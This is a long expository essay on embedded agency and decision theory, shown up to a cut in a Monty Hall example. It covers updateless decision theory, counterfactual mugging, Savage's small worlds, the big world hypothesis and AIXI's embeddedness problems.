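# Embedded agency and the difficulty of specifying in advance what an agent should update on

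## Updating, planning, and agents that are part of their world

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on, made of the same stuff as that world and smaller than the whole. People are embedded agents, and so is any program running on a physical computer. Most of the mathematical theory of rational choice instead describes an agent that stands outside its world, takes in information through a fixed channel, and can consider in advance every input it might receive.

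An agent of that ideal kind can use information in two ways. It can learn something, revise its beliefs and then choose, or it can decide beforehand how to respond to each thing it might learn and later follow that plan. The two procedures lead to the same actions in everyday problems but to different actions in certain others, mostly ones where somebody can predict the agent. The agent must then decide which information should change its beliefs before it chooses and which should only tell it what part of an existing plan to follow. An embedded agent has a further difficulty with the second procedure because it cannot survey everything it might learn. Decision theorists have worked on parts of this problem, as have formal epistemologists, who study belief and evidence mathematically, and researchers in agent foundations, who ask what it takes in principle for a physical thing to reason and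 act.

### Beliefs, evidence and policies

Bayesian theories represent an agent's beliefs by probabilities. The probabilities that the agent holds before a piece of information arrives are its prior, and the information is its evidence. When the agent learns E, the standard rule, conditionalization, replaces the probability of each claim S by its earlier probability given E:

P_new(S) = P_old(S and E) / P_old(E)

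*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 12/52, or 3/13. The observer then notices a mark on the back and knows that only one in five marked cards is a court card, so the probability becomes 1/5.

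The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the change into two stages. First, the probability of E goes to 1 by some route other than inference, such as looking at the card. Then the agent calculates the probabilities of everything else. The formula governs only the second stage, so the agent has to get E from another source.

An agent turns its beliefs into choices by computing the expected value of each action. It multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe, so with two possible observations and two actions there are four policies. A judgement is ex ante when the agent makes it from the beliefs it held before the relevant information arrived. The ex ante best policy is therefore the rule an agent would pick if it had to commit before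 observing anything.

### Why planning and updating normally agree

Hosiasson also wrote of a photographer who has to decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. Suppose that the trip is worth 10 to him if the weather is fine and −6 if it rains, that staying at home is worth 0, and that the chance of fine weather is one half. He can hear a forecast before deciding, and it is right four times in five, both when the weather turns out fine and when it rains.

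If he waits and updates, a good forecast raises his probability of fine weather to 0.8, and going is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, so he goes. After a bad forecast, going is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8, so he stays. If he plans instead, he compares four policies. Always going is worth 2, always staying is worth 0, going only on a good forecast is worth 3.4, and going only on a bad one is worth −1.4. If he follows the best policy, he does the same thing he would have done by updating.

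The reason is general. Write x for an observation, π for a policy and π(x) for the action it assigns to x, and let U(a, x) be the expected value of taking action a after observing x. The ex ante value of the policy is then

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) · U(π(x), x)

Each term in the sum contains a single entry of the policy. Changing the entry for a bad forecast leaves the term for a good forecast alone. So a planner can find the best policy by finding the best action for each x separately:

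max over π of V(π) = Σₓ P(x) · [max over a of U(a, x)]

The left side is the value of the best function from observations to actions. The right side is the value of waiting to see x and then taking the best action. The weight P(x) changes how much a term contributes to the total, but not which action is best within it. Designers of classifiers rely on the same separation. In the University at Buffalo lecture *Bayesian Decision Theory*, the rule that picks the more probable class for each input also has the lowest average error rate, because minimizing the probability of error for every input minimizes the average.

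The equation holds only if P(x) is the same whichever policy the agent adopts. It also assumes that U(a, x) depends on the action at x but not on what the policy prescribes for other observations. When either assumption fails, the terms are no longer separate, and picking the best action for each x one at a time can miss the best policy.

Under the same conditions, free information never lowers expected value. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence. Good compared choosing now with making a costless observation first. Someone who chooses now must take the same action whatever the result, so the best they can expect is the largest value of Σₓ P(x) · U(a, x) for any action a. Someone who looks first can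 choose the best action for each result x, so they can expect the sum of the largest values of P(x) · U(a, x) for each x. That sum cannot be smaller, because the second person is free to take the same action every time. It is strictly larger unless some single action is best after every result. The photographer's expected utility is 2 without the forecast and 3.4 with it.

Torsell traces the idea further back, to Hosiasson's paper, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey that Brian Skyrms found in Cambridge in 1986, and to Leonard Savage's 1954 book. In all these versions, the agent already has its beliefs at the start. In Good's proof, it also starts with a complete list of the possible results of the observation.

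The word "free" has to exclude many cases. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel, but not after reading a summary that names the villain. In another of his examples, an agent must take a black or a white box and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. If the predictor expected it not to look, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents in expectation by its earlier beliefs. Looking lowers the expected payoff because the act of looking is evidence about what the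 boxes contain, even though the weather is irrelevant to them.

Schwarz's calculation assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent values an action by what the action would cause. In the main rival theory, evidential decision theory, the agent values an action by what it should expect on learning that it had taken that action.

### A coin toss that separates them

In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, published *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), which describes a problem in which planning and updating give opposite answers. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent first learns of the arrangement when Omega appears, explains it, and reports that the coin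 has landed heads.

Ex ante, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Nesov had the sides of the coin the other way round and offered $10,000, which puts the value of paying at $4,950. Nothing in the argument turns on the size of the prize, as long as it exceeds what Omega asks for.

An agent that conditionalizes on what Omega has told it assigns probability 1 to heads and 0 to tails. Paying costs $100 and brings nothing back, since the $1,000 belonged to a branch that did not happen, so the agent refuses, and its arithmetic is correct. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory refuses when Omega asks, though it would have seen the value of agreeing if somebody had asked it before the toss.

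The terms can no longer be evaluated separately, because what the agent receives on tails depends on what its policy prescribes for heads. If the arrival of the $1,000 counts as an observation, its probability is one half under a policy of paying and zero under a policy of refusing, so the probabilities of x depend directly on the policy.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the dependence more plainly with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict an artificial agent from its source code has written a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher would lose as much if the agent didn't pay, and so releases the virus only when quite sure of being paid. An agent that waits until the virus is out to decide will pay, because paying loses less money, and the researcher releases the virus because they predict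 this. An agent with a policy of refusing never observes the virus, because the researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release it.

The problem does not require perfect prediction, only an opponent who understands the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a card game that they describe as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by stating p honestly. Once Alice has drawn a low card, showing it seems best because she then loses nothing. However, Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her expected loss before the draw is therefore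 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she holds.

People disagree about whether the agent should pay Omega. An agent that knew of the game beforehand could have committed itself to paying, and Nesov mentions a contract with a third party that would make refusal cost $1,000. He rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. One commenter on his post defended paying by imagining the other branch, in which Omega says it would have paid the agent but predicted a refusal. Anyone in that position would wish they were the kind of agent that pays. However, the agent Omega asks is on the branch where paying loses money. LessWrong's entry on the problem reports that intuitions vary with how the problem is presented and that, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, most people say yes once Omega is a regular feature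 of the environment. But a regular Omega would also mean future tosses, which give even an agent that updates a reason to care about being predictably willing to pay.

### Updateless decision theory

An updateful agent chooses each action using the beliefs it holds after learning. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior beliefs, even after learning more, so it pays Omega when an updateful agent would refuse.

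The name comes from updateless decision theory, which grew out of *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), a post that the cryptographer Wei Dai published on LessWrong in August 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, this was five months after Nesov's puzzle. The post does not yet use the phrase "updateless decision theory". Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Any program in the world that runs S on X will then receive Y. If the physical world is such a program, S can choose the Y whose consequences, across all the places where S runs, rank highest in its preferences.

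The algorithm never eliminates the possibilities that X rules out and rescales the rest. If a possible world never calls S on X, and nothing in it depends on that output, then the choice makes no difference there and the algorithm can ignore that world. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction in the tails world depends on what S does on heads. So the algorithm gives up the money, provided it judges that its output is tied closely enough to the prediction.

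An updateless agent still uses its observations to look up what its policy prescribes. In Wei Dai's second example, someone draws balls one after another from an urn with five red and five white balls, while the AI states the probability that the next is red. It earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The policy here is a function from histories to predictions, and the one with the best average score returns the proportion of red balls left: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An updateful agent, which conditionalizes on each draw, would give the same answers because nobody in this problem reacts to the policy as a whole.

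In February 2010 Wei Dai published a correction. The first version had the algorithm look for the best output for the input it had received, on the assumption that the best overall strategy would fall out of such choices. He found a game in which it apparently does not. Two identical agents receive different inputs and do well only if their outputs differ, and neither can secure this by reasoning about its own output alone. A policy solves the game at once by assigning one output to the first input and another to the second. The revised theory therefore optimizes over whole functions from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out. For every function f the algorithm computes

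EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the world's history might go, U(E) is the worth of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. It finds the best function, f*, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). As McAllister observes, an algorithm that remembers f* need never calculate an expected utility again. All the thinking comes before the first input.

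Soares and Fallenstein name two earlier philosophical works with related ideas, David Gauthier's 1994 argument for choosing among global policies and a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. They also argue more generally that agents should select policies rather than separate actions. An agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, by adopting the policy that does so, but the reverse is not always possible. They conclude that the policy-selecting agent does better wherever the two differ. This is correct if "better" means better in expectation before the agent observes anything. In the heads branch of counterfactual mugging, however, the updateful agent ends up with $100 more. The argument should persuade someone who is designing an agent or who doesn't yet know how the coin landed, but it is less clear whether it should persuade an agent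 who already knows.

It also leaves open from which earlier standpoint the agent should judge. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who rewards exactly those agents that would refuse Omega. Suppose No-mega also pays $1,000, and let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $450 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $1,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. One reader replied that once Omega has appeared, Omega's existence is nearly certain and No-mega's is still far-fetched. Another objected that an updateless agent cannot use this reasoning, because it fixed its policy before Omega appeared. The first reader wanted to update on meeting Omega but not on the coin. That combination may be sensible, but it does not follow from the definition of "updateless".

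The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evaluated from before the prediction, taking only the box is the better policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that causal decision theory's verdict depends on the time from which the agent evaluates its policy. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist planning at any time after birth could not influence what is in the box, and would still plan to take both the box and the $1,000.

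### Agents inside their world

The discussion so far assumes that the agent has a list of possible observations. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge in a footnote that a function from observations to actions presupposes that someone has identified the observations. This assumption is harmless for AIXI, a well-known theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It holds a probability distribution over all computable environments and picks actions with high expected reward across them. Each action is a function of the history of signals up to that point, so AIXI has a policy by construction.

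Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, since they are made of different stuff from their environment and interact with it only at set points. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts on it only with the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy, by contrast, is playing real life, and she is part of the universe she acts on.

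"Embedded Agency" lists four complications for Emmy, its example of an embedded agent, and each affects whether she can write a policy. First, she has no well-defined input and output channels. A large enough world may contain other copies of her, which makes it unclear which events count as her receiving information and which as her acting. Second, she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete and accurate description of it, let alone a response to every possible course of events. Third, she can reason about herself and improve herself. Some of what she learns will come from her own thinking, because she is subject to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what she already knows, such as a digit of pi she has not yet computed. Finally, she is made of parts like those around her. Events can alter the memory that holds her plan, and processes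 she starts to carry out the plan may come to work against it.

Demski and Garrabrant think Emmy's difficulty differs from Alexei's in kind as well as in scale, so she is more than a rough copy of him with a shorter list of hypotheses and coarser probabilities. AIXI's best results assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and that assumption fails for an agent smaller than its world. They write that updateless decision theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations." But a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities (philosophers call this awareness growth), and its earlier self could not have planned responses to possibilities it had not thought of.

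Yet the reasons for planning ahead apply to Emmy at least as strongly as to Alexei. She shares her world with others who can study her and act on what they expect her to do. If she updates on everything as she learns it, she will refuse Omega, pay the blackmailer and show Bob her low card. What would an agent like her need in order to specify in advance what to update on?

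## Why a complete plan does not fit inside the agent

To specify everything in advance, Emmy would have to know what she might learn and the best response to each possibility. The simplest argument that she cannot do this is that the plan would be too large. A complete plan needs a response for every set of information the agent might receive, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the amount of information. Unless the agent takes in very little, the plan will not fit inside it. This argument is older than the term "embedded agent", but it needs qualifying, because a short rule can cover many cases, and an agent with room for a plan may still lack the means to choose it.

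### Savage's two proverbs

Leonard Savage raised the problem in the 1954 book that gave Bayesian decision theory much of its modern form. In his omelet example, somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A table with a row for each act and a column for each state of the egg shows the six possible consequences. In a later edition of the book, *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world.

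He considers two objections and answers both by enlarging the table. The first is that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. The table then needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of egg and culinary fact. The second is that a spoiled omelet may force a further decision about breakfast. "Break into bowl" then covers more than one act, and the table needs one row for breaking the egg and having toast if the omelet is spoiled, and another for breaking it and taking the family to a restaurant. A chain of decisions thus becomes one decision about a policy. Any such objection can be answered this way, but each answer makes the table larger.

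Savage summed up this way of deciding with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its logical end, the first proverb would require you to consider every conceivable policy for the rest of your life, in the smallest detail and against every unknown state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being can do anything remotely like it, not because you might later regret the plan. He added that nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way, however far they reasonably trim the states and acts. His objection applies only to planners with limits, whereas an objection from regret would apply just as much to Alexei, who can hold every possible game in his head.

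Savage kept the "look before you leap" principle anyway. He thought that people who cross a bridge when they come to it are confining their attention to a world small enough for them to look before they leap within it. A small world is a description of a decision that leaves out nearly everything. Savage admitted that he had no criteria for choosing one, and he doubted that anyone could state sharp general principles for doing so. He relied on experience and on the considerable agreement that people reach in practice.

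Choosing a small world also means choosing what to update on, since an agent can respond only to differences that its table contains. The choice can also determine what the agent does. If the table for counterfactual mugging has a column for each side of the coin, paying has an expected gain of $450. If the agent draws up its table after seeing heads and leaves out the column for tails, paying loses $100. Both tables are right about the columns they contain, and Savage's theory gives no reason to prefer either one.

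### Binmore's large worlds

The economist Ken Binmore thinks later Bayesians have forgotten Savage's restriction. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that they treat Bayesian decision theory as though it always gave the rational way to choose, as he had in his 2009 book *Rational Decisions*. In *Making decisions in large worlds* he turns the proverbs into definitions. You are in a small world if you can always look before you leap, and in a large world if there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. He argues that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, so a general account of rational decision has to look beyond it.

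*Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* illustrates the contrast with two manufacturers. One makes cans, and it can safely claim that no other design uses less tin. The other designs aircraft flight control systems, and the operating conditions are so complex and uncertain that there may be no optimal design.

Savage's account of what his postulates are for supports Binmore here. He used them mainly to check his decisions for consistency. If he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable, and when he compared the three preferences he found it easy to reverse one. This test only works for preferences that someone can compare, and in a large world most of the preferences that would have to be consistent concern situations the agent has never considered. The theory derives an agent's probabilities from its consistent preferences, so an agent that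 cannot compare its preferences cannot be sure that it has a coherent prior to plan from.

Defenders can answer that Savage's theory always had this restriction. His son Sam wrote *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) in reply to *Radical Uncertainty*, a book that makes a complaint much like Binmore's. He explains that his father sought a formal approach under idealized circumstances and claimed optimal choices only for small worlds. A large world is therefore not a counterexample to the theory. The elder Savage's remark about bridges suggests a stronger answer, which is that anyone who faces a large world has to simplify it somehow and can then use Bayesian methods.

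That answer works well for the photographer, who can decide on Saturday that only the forecast matters, but it helps much less with an agent that wants to be updateless. Such an agent draws up its small world when the bridge comes into view, and by then it has already learned a lot, all of which may affect what it puts in the table. It is updateful about whatever it learned beforehand, however carefully it plans inside each small world.

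### Counting the policies

A world quickly stops being small as an agent sees more of it. Suppose the agent sees n bits and then picks one of two actions. It can face 2^n situations. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each situation, so there are 2^(2^n) policies.

| Bits seen (n) | Situations, 2^n | Policies, 2^(2^n) | Ordered pairs of situations, 2^(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
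| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 1,048,576 |

The photographer's problem is the top row. With ten bits, the agent can easily store a policy, since 1,024 yes-or-no entries take up 128 bytes, about as much as a sentence of text. Finding the best policy is harder. If the payoff in each situation depends only on the action taken there, the agent can choose for each situation separately, which takes 2,048 evaluations. If somebody responds to the policy as a whole, this shortcut fails, and in the worst case there is no other. For any policy, we can describe a world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes the rest, so an agent that considers all such worlds possible can only try the policies one by one. A computer that had tested a trillion policies a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^30 of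 the roughly 10^308 possible policies.

With more bits, the table itself becomes impossible to store. A short text message contains roughly 300 bits. A table with a row for every possible 300-bit string has about 2 × 10^90 rows, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.

To fill in the table well, the agent also has to know how its world responds to it. Suppose its action in any one situation can affect what happens in every other, as the answer on heads affects the payment on tails, and that these effects simply add up. The agent then needs a figure for each ordered pair of situations, which makes 2^n × 2^n, or 2^(2n), figures. For ten bits that is just over a million. If the effect of one response can instead depend on all the others, as it does with the lock, the agent needs a separate figure for every policy. And if the bits arrive one at a time and each can depend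 on the whole policy, a full description needs a probability for every combination of policy, history and next bit. That takes about 2 × 2^n × 2^(2^n) numbers, or 2^1035 for ten bits.

So even under the generous assumption, a plan with a thousand rows depends on a million facts about the world. This casts some doubt on the idea that an agent can choose a policy before learning anything. In a textbook problem, the updateless agent has the facts from the start because the theorist wrote them into its prior. An actual agent has to get them from somewhere, and if it learns them itself, it will have learned a great deal, and responded to what it learned, before it has a plan.

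The count is exaggerated in one way, since it treats every string of bits as a separate situation. The photographer does not need separate entries for the same forecast read in a cheerful voice and in a dull one. An agent can reduce a huge table to a few rows by merging observations. But merging is safe only if nothing in the world treats the merged cases differently, which the agent would also have to know.

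### Short programs for long tables

An agent might store its policy as a procedure, just as people learn a procedure for multiplication instead of memorizing every product. Across the ten draws in Wei Dai's urn problem, the AI could face any of 671 different histories. The one-line rule "state the proportion of red balls among those left" covers all of them.

Most policies have no such summary. There are fewer than 2^1000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and each computes at most one policy, so fewer than one in 16 million of the 2^1024 policies for ten bits has a program at least 25 bits shorter than the written-out table. This is a weak objection, though, because a typical policy assigns actions to situations with no pattern, and nobody would want one. The policies worth having may well be among the few that compress.

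So a complete plan can fit inside a small agent, if a plan means a rule that returns a response to whatever turns up. The remaining difficulty is choosing the rule. Even if the agent considers only programs of up to 100 bits, it has more than 10^30 candidates. More importantly, it can rank two candidates only if it knows how each performs. The urn rule was easy to find because the problem states what is in the urn and nobody reacts to the AI's predictions, so one can work out the best answer for each history separately.

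Even a very short policy can be hard to choose in advance, as in counterfactual mugging. To choose between "pay" and "refuse", the agent needs to know how likely it is to meet Omega and how likely it is to meet No-mega, who rewards refusal. It might find out by investigating, or by simulating what would happen under each policy. Either way, it obtains an unplanned observation, which is information it had not planned how to respond to, unlike the plannable observations that its policy covers.

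### When the true world is not on the list

So far the agent has had a correct model of its world, and the difficulty has been deciding how to use it. But the agent may have no correct model, because the real world may not be in its hypothesis space. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that helped to found the study of embedded agency, calls this the problem of realizability, or of the "grain of truth".

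This failure can occur without the other one. The photographer has only four policies to compare, and he prefers to go only when the forecast is good because he assumes that the forecast is right four times in five. If it is really no better than a coin toss, that policy is worth 1, while always going is worth 2. He has compared all four policies without a mistake in the arithmetic, but his plan is wrong because his assumption is wrong. Chess has the opposite problem. The rules fit on a page and fully specify how the pieces move, but Savage was right that nobody can plan a whole game.

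More evidence cannot make up for a hypothesis the agent left out, because conditionalization keeps any claim that starts with probability zero at zero. If the photographer initially gives zero probability to the forecast being worthless, no number of wet Sundays will convince him that it is.

The agent also may not settle on the least bad of its hypotheses. An agent might be sure that a coin is biased, with a chance of heads of either 2/3 or 1/3, when the coin is actually fair. If it starts with even odds, its odds in favour of the first hypothesis after h heads and t tails are 2^(h − t) to 1. The difference h − t follows a random walk, and after 10,000 tosses it is typically around 80 in one direction or the other. The agent is then certain of a false hypothesis, at odds of more than a trillion trillion to one. With more tosses, it will eventually become just as certain of the other hypothesis,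 and it will keep switching between the two forever. At almost any point, a plan based on its current beliefs would have it bet heavily on a bias that doesn't exist.

This is normal for an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent cannot store even one valid hypothesis about its whole world. An agent with k bits of memory has 2^k possible memory states. A world consisting of that agent and one more bit has 2^(k+1) states, so the agent cannot have a different description for each. A fractal can contain exact miniatures of itself because it has infinite detail, which an agent with finite memory lacks.

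Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, said in a 2022 interview (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*) that researchers had given this situation little attention in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. To deal with it, she and her collaborators developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory that does not assume the true environment is on the agent's list.

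### AIXI as part of its own world

Even AIXI's hypothesis space, which covers every computable environment, does not include an environment that contains AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. The original formulation avoids this problem by treating the agent's actions as coming from outside the environment.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that treats its actions and the percepts it receives as a single sequence and tries to explain both by the same rules. It uses the universal distribution, a weighted mixture that includes every computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences. Since the process that picks the actions lies outside this mixture, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

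They then place joint AIXI in a very simple environment that returns whatever bit the agent outputs. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI always keeps this probability above some fixed positive level, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. No computable procedure can produce the action sequences on which joint AIXI fails, but the pattern it misses, that each percept copies the action, is obvious.

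The failure depends on a technicality. The universal distribution allows for sequences that stop, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. If the agent rescales them to add up to one, then in any deterministic environment that keeps running, the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever the adversary does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but leave the question open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce one of the bad sequences, so their result shows that one guarantee is missing but not how joint AIXI would behave if someone ran it.

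*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI to illustrate these failures, not as a good design. Another problem, according to the paper, is that joint AIXI probably lies outside even the enlarged class of hypotheses, so the history that joint AIXI and its environment produce together may also lie outside that class.

An earlier construction does bring the agent inside its own hypothesis space. Researchers at MIRI gave both AIXI and the environments it considers access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. Agent and environments are then equally hard to compute, and the true world can be one of the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problems they found, but they say its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. The length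 of its table therefore doesn't constrain it. Emmy could include the true world among her hypotheses this way only if she also had unlimited computing power, which she has no prospect of getting.

### The big world hypothesis

Machine learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton reached a related position from a practical direction, and in 2024 they set it out as the big world hypothesis. Javed had defined it in an earlier talk, summarized in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) from Amii, a research institute in Alberta. The hypothesis is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best policy, or the values of the states it might reach, even with infinite data. In the talk, Javed showed that algorithms that work well when a network has capacity to spare can fail in this setting. He favoured algorithms that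 need little computation and keep learning throughout.

This preference for continual learning makes sense even in a world whose rules never change. Suppose a quantity alternates forever between 0 and 10, staying at each value for a hundred steps. The agent has room to store one number, which it uses as its prediction. The best fixed prediction is 5, with a squared error of 25 at every step. If the agent instead stores the last value it saw, a method known in the literature as tracking, it makes a squared error of 100 once every hundred steps, for an average of 1. An agent with a counter could predict every switch, but this one has no room for a counter.

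Tracking beats the permanent guess here only because the blocks last longer than four steps; with shorter blocks, it would do worse. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) studies a more general trade-off of this kind, between learning new tasks efficiently and retaining old ones, in linear models trained by gradient descent. It bounds the learner's error during learning, whereas earlier work bounded how much the learner later forgets. Its central quantity is a critical task duration.

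A small agent that predicts whatever it saw last still has a policy, because that rule assigns a prediction to every history. The agent can fix its learning rule and leave open what it will come to believe. The big world hypothesis gives it a reason not to fix its beliefs, but it still has to choose the learning rule, and only someone who knew how the quantity behaves could have compared 25 with 1.

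In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues try to derive the agent's limits from embedding itself. Earlier work had imposed them by hand, for example by capping memory. They model a world as a computation that can run any algorithm and in which each small region changes according to its immediate neighbourhood. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a world, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. When the world can affect that internal state only through the input cells, the patch behaves like an ordinary agent with memory that sees only part of its environment.

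Because the patch is finite, it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. Without outside input, a machine with N internal states must return to one of them within N steps and then repeat itself, so it can never generate a cycle longer than N. The surrounding world has no such bound. The count of policies suggested for particular cases that some input-output behaviour is out of reach, and this argument establishes it in general. It does not establish that the agent would have wanted any of that behaviour.

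The stronger claim in the paper is that an agent does worse if it stops learning. To prove it, Lewandowski and colleagues define a goal called interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that does so when given y. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but easy to predict from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity is suboptimal once it stops learning. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) proposed these two conditions for a good test of continual learning in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*. However, the second result depends heavily on the choice of goal. Nobody can compute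 K in general, so the working version scores the agent by how much smaller its prediction errors are when its predictor keeps learning than when the predictor stays frozen. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero by definition. An agent that seeks money or photographs might lose nothing by ceasing to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a speculative thesis.

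In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, there is no outside world. The agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, while a simple predictor learns online to forecast its next one. The agent's policy is a neural network that learns to act in ways that the learning predictor can forecast but a frozen copy cannot. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind, failed to sustain interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep networks without nonlinear units sustained it by producing a slowly changing wave, and they did better with more capacity, especially more layers. The networks had at most four layers, and the researchers warn that an instability in the training method may explain part of the difference between the two kinds. The experiment helps show which networks can keep learning, but it does not test whether a real environment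 is too big to plan for.

Researchers still dispute whether the world is too big in practice. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models converge on a common representation of reality as they grow. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, training on a rich enough range of simulated worlds might give an agent the function that generates the real one. If the big world hypothesis is right, the agent will always have to decide what to remember and forget, and more computing power may not close the gap between agent and world, because it also lets the agent sense the world in finer detail.

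Even the optimistic outcome would not give the agent a complete plan. The rule of the Game of Life takes a couple of sentences to state, and an agent could know it perfectly. To predict a single cell ten steps ahead, it would still need the current colours of that cell and the 440 cells around it. To predict a hundred steps ahead, it would need the colours of that cell and the 40,400 around it.

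## What counts as the evidence

An agent that cannot write a complete plan could instead keep a short list of possibilities, wait for information, and conditionalize on whatever arrives. To do this it has to know which proposition it has learned, and a single event usually makes many propositions true. Someone who hears that a shop has closed learns that it has closed, and also that somebody thought this worth mentioning. Conditioning on one of these propositions can lead to different beliefs and choices from conditioning on the other, even when the agent tracks only three possibilities.

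### The host's rule in Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, always showing a goat, and offers a switch to the remaining door. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3.

The contestant now knows that there is no car behind door 3. Conditioning on this removes one of three equally likely possibilities and leaves door 1 with a probability of 1/2. But the contestant also knows that the host opened door 3, and to condition on that, the contestant needs to know how the host chooses. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he is free to choose. Let q be the probability that he then opens door 3. Then

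P(host opens door 3) = (1/3 × q) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = (1 + q)/3

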